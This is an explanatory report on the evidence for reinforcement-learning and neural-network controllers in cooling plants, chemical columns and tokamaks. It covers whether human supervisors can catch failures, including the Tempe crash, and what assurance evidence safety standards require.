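*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer comparison. The DeepMind and Google team worked with the building-services company Trane to run a similar algorithm on two cooling plants, one at a university and one in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's tuned rules controlled the plants on alternate days for three months. The AI used 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the other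 site.

An action in this system is a list of 12 settings, including which machines to switch on. At each step, the software works as follows:

1. It draws about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy 59 fixed limits on the settings.
2. An ensemble of networks predicts the energy use of each candidate, along with 24 measured quantities that should stay within limits.
3. The software discards candidates that may break one of those limits, adding a margin for disagreement within the ensemble.
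4. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, and sometimes tries a less familiar one to learn from it.
5. The building's own control system checks the action and may change it.

The 59 limits on settings are guaranteed by design. The other 24 hold only if the predictions are right, and Luo and colleagues write that they found it impossible to guarantee them. The AI broke some of these 24 limits, about as often as Trane's rule-based controller did, partly because some were too tight for either controller. The limits on settings sometimes contradicted each other and left no permitted action, so engineers had to work out with the building's managers which ones were needed. The team also fixed software during the trial. The controller therefore achieved its savings with specialists looking after it, and it might save less without them.

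Researchers disagree about what to call these systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but not Google's data-centre system, which it says may use predictive control. The label matters little for safety, because both systems search over actions using a learned prediction, as MPC does. Unlike MPC, they choose one action at a time and have no terminal set to keep the plant out of states from which it can't avoid violating a constraint.

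### Two valves at a chemical plant

The longest-running case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's existing automation, including advanced process control (the industry's name for MPC and similar methods), had not achieved this. A reinforcement-learning policy from the automation company Yokogawa now sets both valves.

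The reinforcement learning policy at an ENEOS chemical plant was trained on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months it only gave advice, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. It then took direct control within rule-based limits, as an ENEOS manager explains in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators can stop the AI and return to the normal control system.

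The first continuous run lasted 35 days in early 2022, according to Yokogawa (2022). Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after almost a year of field testing. ENEOS now reports more than four years of routine use without problems caused by the model, and about 40% less steam use than under manual control. This comparison doesn't show how a newly designed MPC would have performed. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and nobody outside the two companies has published a check of the figures.

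In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls that several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The calls show that operators were watching the controller but weren't sure they were allowed to switch it off, and an override works only if operators know when to use it without asking.

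### Fusion plasmas, where nobody can step in

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to confine a very hot gas, called a plasma. Each run, or discharge, may last only a second or so. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) let one neural network command all 19 coils of the Swiss tokamak TCV, 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller forms the plasma, then hands control to the network at a preset time. In a test of about 0.9 seconds, the plasma's edge was an average of 0.75 cm (root mean square) from its target, within the goal of 2 cm.

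This network has much wider authority than the cooling and distillation controllers, and it controls a much faster plant. In one experiment, an uncorrected vertical displacement would have almost tripled in about 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control steps. The limits on coil currents also work differently. Simulated runs ended whenever the network broke a limit, so it learned to stay within them, but this kind of training does not prove that it always will.

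On the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U, a learned policy has the narrower job of setting the voltage of the coil that holds the plasma at the right height. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy took over in more than ten discharges, each time for a preset window, after which the normal controller resumed. In seven of them, the team compared the policy's first 100 milliseconds with the normal controller's last 100 before the handover. The average error was typically 1–5 mm for both, and the policy used less voltage every time. However, the policy always ran second, when the normal controller had already settled the plasma.

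In the discharge described in detail, the policy had control for 200 milliseconds. During the second half of that time, the plasma current was falling, and the plasma drifted and oscillated more and more. The policy had trained on a simulation of one earlier discharge, and the plant changed while the policy was controlling it. Ten control windows of that length would total two seconds of operation.

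Reinforcement learning has controlled plasmas on seven tokamaks, according to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own controller is meant for planning discharges offline and has run only in simulation. It attempts a longer and harder task, building up the plasma from a small ring to its final shape. It kept that shape until the end in 58% of 1,024 test scenarios.

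Physicists accept this without the years of trials that plant operators want, partly because they already expect to lose plasmas. Of 251 recent discharges on EXL-50U, 38% ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, mostly because the plasma moved up or down out of control. Disruptions can put severe loads on the machine, but a research team plans for them, whereas a chemical company couldn't run a column that failed in a third of its batches.

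### Advice, and agents that act for the operator

Evonik reported in November 2026 that its Oxeno business uses an AI system called COMPAS to advise operators at chemical plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. The engineers who built it checked a physical model against plant data, used the model to simulate more than a million operating states, and trained neural networks to reproduce the results. The networks recommend an efficient way to run the plant within seconds, while the full calculation can take hours. Operators see the recommendations on a dashboard and decide whether to follow them. Evonik says that the first applications used about 6% less steam per unit of product.

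A bad recommendation can still do harm, but only if an operator follows it. Operators at Google and ENEOS both worked with software that only gave advice before it was allowed to act directly. Advisory use is therefore often a trial period, and people who assess an advisory system should ask whether it may later be given direct control.

Honeywell goes further with Experion Cognition, a control-room platform it introduced in June 2026. Honeywell (2026) says the platform's AI agents "proactively act on behalf of the operator" to resolve abnormal situations. The company demonstrated it at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In several pilots, it predicted alarms 5–10 minutes ahead on average. Honeywell planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026.

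Borouge's own announcement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), says the proof of concept took place in live production. It lists only potential gains, such as up to 20% higher efficiency and up to 15% lower operating costs. Neither announcement specifies which equipment the agents may move, within what limits, how an operator overrides them or how long the agents had control.

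Those details matter more here than at ENEOS, where the policy does a routine job and the operator responds if something goes wrong. Honeywell's agents take over part of that response, and the company expects each operator to look after more of the plant as a result. Any safety calculation that counts the operator as a separate layer of protection would have to be redone, because the agents and the operator may rely on the same sensors and displays.

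### Does the return to the old controller work?

The cooling plants and the distillation column change slowly enough for a person to notice trouble and switch back. In a cooling plant, operators have minutes to see the effects of a wrong setting before the next decision. A tokamak is too fast for this, so the switch back has to be automatic. On EXL-50U, a clock triggers it regardless of the plasma's state.

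Returning to the old controller helps only if it can cope with the state the system is in at the handover, as with the backup controller behind a safety filter. The trials provide little evidence about this. On EXL-50U, the plasma moved a long way after the policy's window had ended, and Xing and colleagues left that motion out of their scores. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each daily handover so that they could separate the two controllers' energy use. Google lists smooth transfers among its safety mechanisms but doesn't report how often they happened. Handovers are the moments that matter most to a supervisor, and a field test should record them separately.

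### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the results come from the developers or owners of these systems, who differ a good deal in what they compared and how much they disclosed.

| System | Reported result | Compared with | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned MPC on a server floor | 6–9% lower cost | A week under the old controllers | Conference paper by the developers |
| Google data centres | About 30% better energy efficiency | The sites' own past | Company article |
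| Trane buildings | 9% and 13% less energy | Old controller on alternate days | Technical report by the developers |
| ENEOS column | About 40% less steam | Manual control | Company statements |
| EXL-50U plasma | Similar accuracy, lower voltage | Normal controller just before | Paper by the developers |
| Insulin network | Similar time in range | The MPC it replaced | Small randomised trial |
| Evonik COMPAS | About 6% less steam | Not specified | Company article |
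| Borouge and Honeywell | "Potential" gains only | Not specified | Company statements |

No outside party has published a check of the figures from Google's data centres, ENEOS, Evonik or Borouge. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that Google's earlier claim that the 2016 advice cut cooling energy by 40% was criticised for lacking peer review.

The results also measure savings and accuracy much better than safety. ENEOS's four years of operation are the strongest record here. If failures occur at a constant rate, four years without a failure show only that failures happen less than about once in 16 months, with 95% confidence. The lowest failure rate that British guidance accepts for an ordinary control system is one in eleven years, and demonstrating that from operation alone would take about 34 failure-free years at the same confidence. The column is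 safe enough to run because its interlocks don't depend on the network.

Researchers have published only mild failures: limits briefly exceeded in the Trane buildings, higher costs on the server floor in some conditions, and the growing oscillation on EXL-50U. The company announcements report none, but speakers at a June 2026 industry panel, which included suppliers of such software, said North American companies were cautious partly because earlier digital experiments had fallen short, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026). Without details of those projects, outsiders cannot tell whether the controllers were unsafe, unprofitable or too much work to maintain.

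## Can a human supervisor catch a failing neural network controller?

A human supervisor can catch a failing controller only if the failure becomes visible while there is still time to respond. There is rarely enough time with cars and other fast machines. Many chemical processes are slow enough, but people are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and a neural network often gives them less to check than an ordinary optimiser does.

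### How long a rescue takes

To rescue a system from a failing controller, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and do it well enough. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop. If the supervisor brakes 3 seconds after the first sign of trouble, the car travels 60 m before braking starts, and a controller running at 10 Hz makes 30 decisions. The supervisor therefore needs a warning at least 100 m from the wall, while an automatic brake could wait until 40 m.

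A supervisor also can't respond to a failure until it is visible. On the wet road, the controller with the dry-road model would start braking about 33 m from the wall. Until the car passes 40 m, this controller behaves like a correct one, so by the time a supervisor can see that it hasn't braked, it is too late to prevent the crash. A supervisor who needs 3 seconds to respond could catch the failure in time only if the controller normally started braking at 100 m, which means slowing down at a gentle 2 m/s². Making a fast controller easy to supervise can greatly reduce its performance.

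Three seconds is close to the average measured takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to brake, steer or press a button after a takeover request or a hazard. Almost all the studies used driving simulators. The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

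Takeover times in real cars can differ from those in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 23 m. They conclude from a review of 100 articles that averages are a poor basis for design, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. A warning timed for the average driver comes too late for this minority. Long driving experience does not guarantee a good response. In the experiment in *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory was the key determinant of a successful takeover, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

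#### Acting well enough

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first press of the brake or turn of the wheel. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which drivers needed eight to ten seconds after a takeover for their speed and steering to settle. A driver who brakes at half force (2.5 m/s²) needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 40 m at full force.

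Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver watches. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took control. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

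A safety calculation is too optimistic if it assumes the danger ends when a person takes control. The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, since a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have had time to work, and the recordings can't show what the assistance would have done if the driver had left it on.

#### Plants that can wait

Operators of slow plants have more time to respond. At the ENEOS column, operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, so a few minutes spent working out what is wrong may do no harm. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process control, makes a similar distinction. A manual shutdown is workable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator thinks, but failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concludes that engineers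 shouldn't build the process if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

### The ironies of automation

Even when a supervisor has time to intervene, automation tends to take away what they need to do so. Bainbridge starts from the premise that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

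Taking over requires skill that fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. An operator who has only watched for years may be inexperienced again, and will take over when something is wrong and the task is harder than usual. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has just been called to the screen by an alarm has not had this preparation.

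According to the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A human supervisor therefore needs an alarm system to monitor the controller, and someone then has to notice if the alarm system fails.

A good controller can also mask a fault from the operator. Suppose a heat exchanger slowly clogs and the controller compensates by opening the cooling valve further. The temperature stays constant until the valve is fully open, and the operator then takes over a plant with no cooling in reserve. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system monitor its own valves for unusual movements, and that it fail obviously instead of gradually.

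Later research on driving supports the point about attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers using partial automation were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, even though they have to watch it at all times. Their mental workload didn't change significantly. Drivers seem to give other things at least some of the attention that assistance is supposed to free for hazards.

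There is less evidence on lost skill. A session in a simulator can't measure what an operator forgets over several years, and Bainbridge's argument relies on older comparisons between experienced and inexperienced operators. Skill loss is plausible, but these studies are not enough to estimate its size.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software and the operator did. The car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s), the same speed as the car in the running example.

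| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down at the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The label switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; no predicted path crosses the car's | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, withholds braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
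| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was crossing. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

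Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless emergency braking. During that second, they relied on the operator. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the impact point when the delay began, so stopping in time would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². The brakes could deliver about 9 m/s², but the software was limited to 7 m/s², and its designers had ruled out hard braking that would only make a crash less severe.

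The operator's phone was streaming a television show. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also called such distraction a typical effect of complacency and criticised Uber for not guarding against it. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars.

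The NTSB thinks an attentive operator would have prevented the crash, and estimates that such a person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The average urgent takeover takes 2.25 seconds, near the low end of that range. That average includes many distracted drivers, so an operator already watching the road would probably have responded faster, but she would still have had little time to spare.

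The Volvo's own automatic emergency brake, a simpler system, might have done better than Uber's, but Uber had switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, though the NTSB also cites supporting tests by outside organisations. When Uber resumed testing, it left the Volvo brake on, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car.

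### Why operators struggle to follow MPC

Chemical plant operators have supervised MPC for decades, so their experience is the closest guide to supervising a neural network in the same role. According to *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, plants seldom let commercial MPC packages run entirely on their own. Control-room operators monitor, check and implement the results, so they need to understand the control loops.

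An ordinary control loop links one measurement to one valve, but MPC adjusts many inputs together and may be responding to conditions elsewhere in the plant or predicted for later. Suppose it reduces the feed to a reactor because its model predicts that a column downstream will reach its pressure limit in 20 minutes. An operator looking at the reactor sees the feed falling while every reading is normal. To judge whether the reduction is right, the operator has to find the predicted pressure, the limit and the link between them, possibly among dozens of variables.

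Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied this work in *The MPC elucidator* using a cognitive task analysis, a structured account of what people need to know and decide in a job. They criticized the usual operating displays, which present MPC as tables of numbers, and designed a decision-support display to replace them. Tables can be enough for a small controller, but Elnawawi observes in a thesis on MPC displays that larger controllers are often much harder to diagnose from tables. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* proposes displays built around the constraints and compares them with current methods on industrial examples.

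A list of the active constraints, the limits that the current plan reaches, is useful because it answers the operator's most likely question. In the reactor example, the display would show the column's pressure limit as active, and the operator could check whether the pressure is really rising or the sensor has failed. If the limit is too strict, the operator can relax it and leave the controller on.

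The controller is hardest to follow just after its task changes. If a sensor fails and someone removes its measurement from the problem, MPC calculates a new optimum without it and may move several valves at once. These movements may be correct for the new problem, but an operator who didn't expect them has good reason to doubt them. The easiest response is to switch MPC off. An operator can also set a variable's upper and lower limits so close together that the optimiser has almost no freedom, so the controller still counts as switched on but does little.

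Trust and pride in the job also matter. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control on night shifts unless managers were present. Few researchers have measured how often operators switch MPC off, or how often doing so is the right decision.

### What a neural network adds to the problem

A neural network is harder to supervise when it replaces the optimiser than when it supplies only the prediction model. With the optimiser still in place, a supervisor can read its plan and its list of active constraints. A network that replaces it often outputs only the next input. If the network closes a valve, the supervisor has no predicted path to compare with later measurements and no active constraint to explain the move. Designers can restore part of this information by training the network to output a whole plan, as Hose and colleagues do, or by simulating the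 network forward on a model of the plant.

A readable plan can still be wrong in a way that no display reveals. With the 4 m camera error from the earlier example, the plan on the screen would look correct until the crash. An ensemble trained only on dry roads would not indicate any added uncertainty on a wet one. To catch such errors, a supervisor needs information that the controller doesn't use, such as the view through the windscreen or a separate gauge.

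Networks can also change their output abruptly. The two-neuron network in the verification example goes from no braking to full braking within 2 m, which takes a tenth of a second at 20 m/s. MPC's output can also jump, but an engineer can usually trace the jump to a constraint that has just become active. A jump in a network's output may come from an input slightly outside its training data, with no event in the plant to explain it. Months of smooth operation then do little to help a supervisor predict what the network will do next.

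Bainbridge described this problem long before neural networks controlled plants. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she writes. At best, the operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If the operator has to check the details, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Slowing down a network that was chosen because it answers within microseconds would remove the reason for using it.

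### Approving actions, vetoing them or setting limits

Having a supervisor approve every action is realistic only for slow decisions, such as a new valve setting every 15 minutes. A controller that runs at 10 Hz would need 36,000 approvals an hour. Even slow approvals are tiring, as Google's operators found. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Supervisors may also approve actions without thinking. Bainbridge mentions that people who have to log readings can write them down without noticing what the numbers are.

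Watching with the power to veto, as the operator did in Tempe, takes less effort, but it depends on the kind of attention that people find hardest to maintain. The role is much more promising when good alarms alert the supervisor and there is time to respond, as in a process plant with several minutes to spare.

A supervisor can also set limits before the controller starts, without time pressure, and let software enforce them. For example, a driver who sees rain could tell the planner to assume a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² instead of 6, so that the car starts braking 40 m from the wall. This takes a few seconds at the kerb, but a driver who noticed the error while approaching the wall would have no time to correct it. However, people set limits only for dangers they have thought of, and they may set them badly, as the contradictory limits in the Trane buildings showed.

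Human-factors researchers often rank such roles by "level of automation". Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that models based on these levels predict how well people perform in complex work. A designer should therefore not assume that a more manual role is safer. Timing the plant's own operators in a simulator of that plant would give better evidence.

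For fast loops, setting limits in advance is the only one of these roles that gives people enough time to use their judgement. Slow loops can combine limits with a veto, and approval makes sense during a trial period, while operators and engineers are still learning what the network does.

### Which remedies have a measured effect?

The best measurements again come from driving. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, which removes many other differences between experiments. The last column converts the change in time into distance travelled at 20 m/s.

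| Comparison | Average reduction in takeover time | Distance saved |
|---|---|---|
| An alert instead of none | 0.58 s | 12 m |
| A sound instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s | 28 m |
| No handheld device instead of one | 1.33 s | 27 m |
| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s | 20 m |

The figure for sound comes from five or fewer studies. The savings can't simply be added together, because someone who is already alert has less to gain from a better alarm.

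*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, another meta-analysis, covers 51 studies and reports a larger effect for alerts. It found that alerts shorten takeover time by 64.7% and displays projected onto the windscreen shorten it by 14.8%. But it associates urgent requests with slower takeovers and heavy traffic with faster ones, and Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both points. The evidence that alerts shorten takeover time is fairly secure, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

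The same meta-analysis found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations could cause both the haste and the crashes, so the correlation doesn't prove that a quick response is harmful. But it is a reason to test alarms by how the episode ends as well as by how soon the driver reacts. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but worsen if the warning comes far too early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

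False alarms are the main problem with alarms based on a network's uncertainty. The image monitor described earlier raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. If the network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the supervisor gets about 36,000 false alarms for every real failure, and nobody would keep responding to them. Such an alarm is more useful as an automatic trigger for a mild precaution, such as slowing down or widening the safety margins, which can happen often without tiring the supervisor.

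The case for displaying the predicted trajectory, the active constraints and the safety filter's interventions still rests mostly on design logic. If an engineer can diagnose a controller with a new display, the information is useful, but a supervisor on a night shift may not look at it. In the missing experiment, operators would run a simulated plant with and without the display while researchers introduced faults in the network. The researchers would count how many faults the operators caught in time and how many of the controller's correct actions they overrode. Until someone runs this experiment for a given plant, safety calculations should include little credit for the display.

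Practice has better support, at least over short periods, since people take over about one second faster the second time than the first. Part of that gain probably comes from participants learning what to expect in the experiment. Bainbridge suggests that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. Training fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic simulator, but no simulator can reproduce unforeseen faults, so training also has to cover general strategies for diagnosis. She ends this argument with the irony that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

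### When intervention makes things worse

Besides failing to act, supervisors sometimes override automation that is working correctly. The phone calls from ENEOS's operators suggest that this is more likely when a controller saves energy by making unfamiliar moves. Even a justified intervention can cause damage. One of Uber's operators took control, steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

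As a neural network becomes safer, a human supervisor can start to cause more accidents than they prevent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network makes an error that would cause an accident once in 10,000 hours, and the supervisor catches 90% of these errors. The supervisor also overrides a correct action once in 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of these overrides causes an accident. In 100,000 hours there would be ten accidents without the supervisor and two with one, one from a missed error and one from a mistaken override. If engineers then made the network ten times safer, there would be 1.0 accidents without the supervisor and 1.1 with one. In practice, the supervisor would probably start to do net harm before the network became that safe, because people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, as research cited by the NTSB has found.

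Some control loops are safer without human intervention at any plausible error rate. Nobody can correct a plasma that drifts out of control in under a millisecond, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) exists because pilots sometimes can't save themselves. Regulators may still require a supervisor's override in such loops, even though it could cause an accident and would almost never prevent one.

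However, people notice things that no sensor measures, and their interventions are not random. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the vehicle ahead was growing larger in their view faster than it would have if the modelled human had been driving, so they were responding, at least in part, to a real difference in how the car was being driven.

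Designers can keep much of this benefit and limit the damage by sending the supervisor's commands through the same safety filter as the network's. A mistaken override still reduces production or comfort somewhat, but the filter rejects any input that would take the plant out of the safe set. The filter itself could fail, so on plants where stopping is safe, the supervisor also needs a stop control that bypasses it.

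## What evidence do safety standards and regulators require?

Standards and regulators require much less evidence for a neural network that only makes a plant run efficiently than for one that people's safety depends on. If separate equipment can shut the plant down, most of the evidence concerns that equipment and how often the network forces it to act. Many of the detailed rules for networks that people's safety depends on are still drafts, and several cover only networks that stop learning before they go into service.

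### Why conventional software assurance fits a network badly

Engineers who write safety-critical software break the written requirements down into smaller ones for each piece of code. They record which requirement each line of code implements and which test checks each requirement. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code's statements and branches that the tests have run. A line that no test has run indicates a missing test or a function that isn't in the requirements.

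A trained network can pass such checks and still be wrong. The two-neuron network in the verification example starts braking 42 m from the wall and brakes fully at 40 m. Suppose training had produced thresholds of 38 and 36 m instead:

u = 2.5 max(0, 38 − d) − 2.5 max(0, 36 − d).

Engineers test the network at 45 m, where the car should coast, and at 35 m, where it should brake fully. Both outputs are correct, and the two tests run every branch of the code. But at 40 m the car is still coasting, so it hits the wall. The code is correct, but two numbers that no requirement specified are wrong. An engineer could spot this in a network with two neurons by reading the formula, but in a network with thousands of weights, nobody can tell whether a single weight is right by looking at it.

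The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) treats learned systems differently because engineers may not be able to describe a network's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, and they can't separate that behaviour from the data and the learning process. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews existing aviation standards and explains why engineers can't reliably use them for AI.

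EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which Aviation Today (2021) described when the agency first proposed it. It shifts the checks from the code to the data sets, the training, and whether performance carries over to data the network has not seen. The code that runs the network still gets an ordinary review. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), makes a similar distinction between the software libraries, which engineers can review under existing standards, and the trained model, which they usually cannot.

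The technical report also lists the lack of a specification as a problem in testing AI. This is less of a problem for approximate MPC than for most networks, because engineers can compare the network's output with the optimiser's at any state. A network that estimates distance from camera images has no such reference, so its developers depend on measured examples.

### An assurance case for a reactor

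An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline-inspection underwater vehicle whose developers built such a case. They also verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that interpret the vehicle's sonar images.

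Suppose a company wants to use a learned MPC on a cooled chemical reactor that becomes dangerous above 200 °C. The planner must keep the temperature below 165 °C, and a separate trip stops the feed and starts emergency cooling at 180 °C. The top claim might be that an accident happens at most once in 1,000 years, as long as the feed and the cooling water stay within stated ranges. The supporting claims could look like this, with invented numbers:

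| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The stated ranges cover how the plant really runs | Several years of plant records; interviews with operators | A new supplier's feed reacts faster |
| The training data cover those ranges | Amount of data from each part of the range, including start-ups and the hottest weeks | The old controller kept the plant too steady for the data to be informative |
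| The model's error stays below 3 °C over a ten-minute plan | Tests on data not used in training | The tests contain few unusual situations |
| The planner respects its limit for any such error | Proof of recursive feasibility; timing tests on the plant's computer | The solver sometimes runs late |
| If the error grows larger, the old controller takes over in time | Faults introduced on purpose; handovers from hot states | The monitor relies on the faulty sensor |
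| The trip has to act at most once in ten years | Plant history; trial operation | The trial is too short |
| The trip works at least 99 times in 100 | Regular tests; failure records for its parts | The trip shares a part with the controller |

The table shows where the argument needs most support. Suppose the error stayed below 3 °C in 1,000 independent test plans. We could then be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of further plans would exceed that limit. But a year contains 52,560 ten-minute intervals, so this would still allow about 160 excessive errors a year. The safety case therefore also needs to establish that almost none of these errors would take the reactor from 165 to 180 °C, on the grounds that the controller replans with new measurements and the old controller can take over. An assessor should spend more time on that argument than on the network's average accuracy.

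The company should test the handover on the plant as well as in simulation. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's run-time monitors detected faults that engineers had injected, and the hardware tests also exposed limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

An assurance case can be neatly organised and still wrong. The people who write it usually want approval, so they have a reason to look only for supporting evidence. An independent assessor can use the last column of the table as a list of things to try to prove. Even so, Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

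### How much can testing show?

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure that British guidance allows for the best protective systems, a company would need three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand identical plants. If one failure happened during the test, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, or 541,000 years.

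A computing cluster that simulated a million hours of operation every hour would finish the required testing in about four months, but its result would apply only to the simulator. If the simulator has no wet roads, the car with the dry-road model will never crash in it, however many hours it runs. Real operation has a milder form of this weakness, since a year of steady production provides little evidence about start-ups.

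A failure-free test record that is too short can't show how safe a system is, though it doesn't mean the system is dangerous. Testing also can't show that conventional software achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers accept this limit for conventional software because they can inspect the design and trace it to requirements, but a trained network lacks this evidence.

Tests are more useful for modest claims, though they still take longer than most trials. Suppose the reactor's trip acted once in ten years under the old controller. If it doesn't act during the learned controller's first year, the 95% upper bound on the rate is three times a year, or thirty times the old rate. Showing that the rate is no higher than before would take 30 years without a trip.

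Engineers can learn faster by counting milder events. If the temperature rose above 170 °C on 50 occasions a year under the old controller and 20 under the new one, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But engineers can use this comparison to predict the number of trips only if mild and severe excursions have the same causes. A learned controller could hold the temperature more steadily on ordinary days and fail badly on a few unusual ones.

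### How much credit does the safety layer deserve?

Because nobody can demonstrate a very low failure rate for one complex component, engineers combine several components with modest ones. With the old controller, the reactor's trip has to act 0.1 times a year. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, the expected number of accidents is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

or one in a thousand years. The controller needs no special certification for this, only a believable demand rate.

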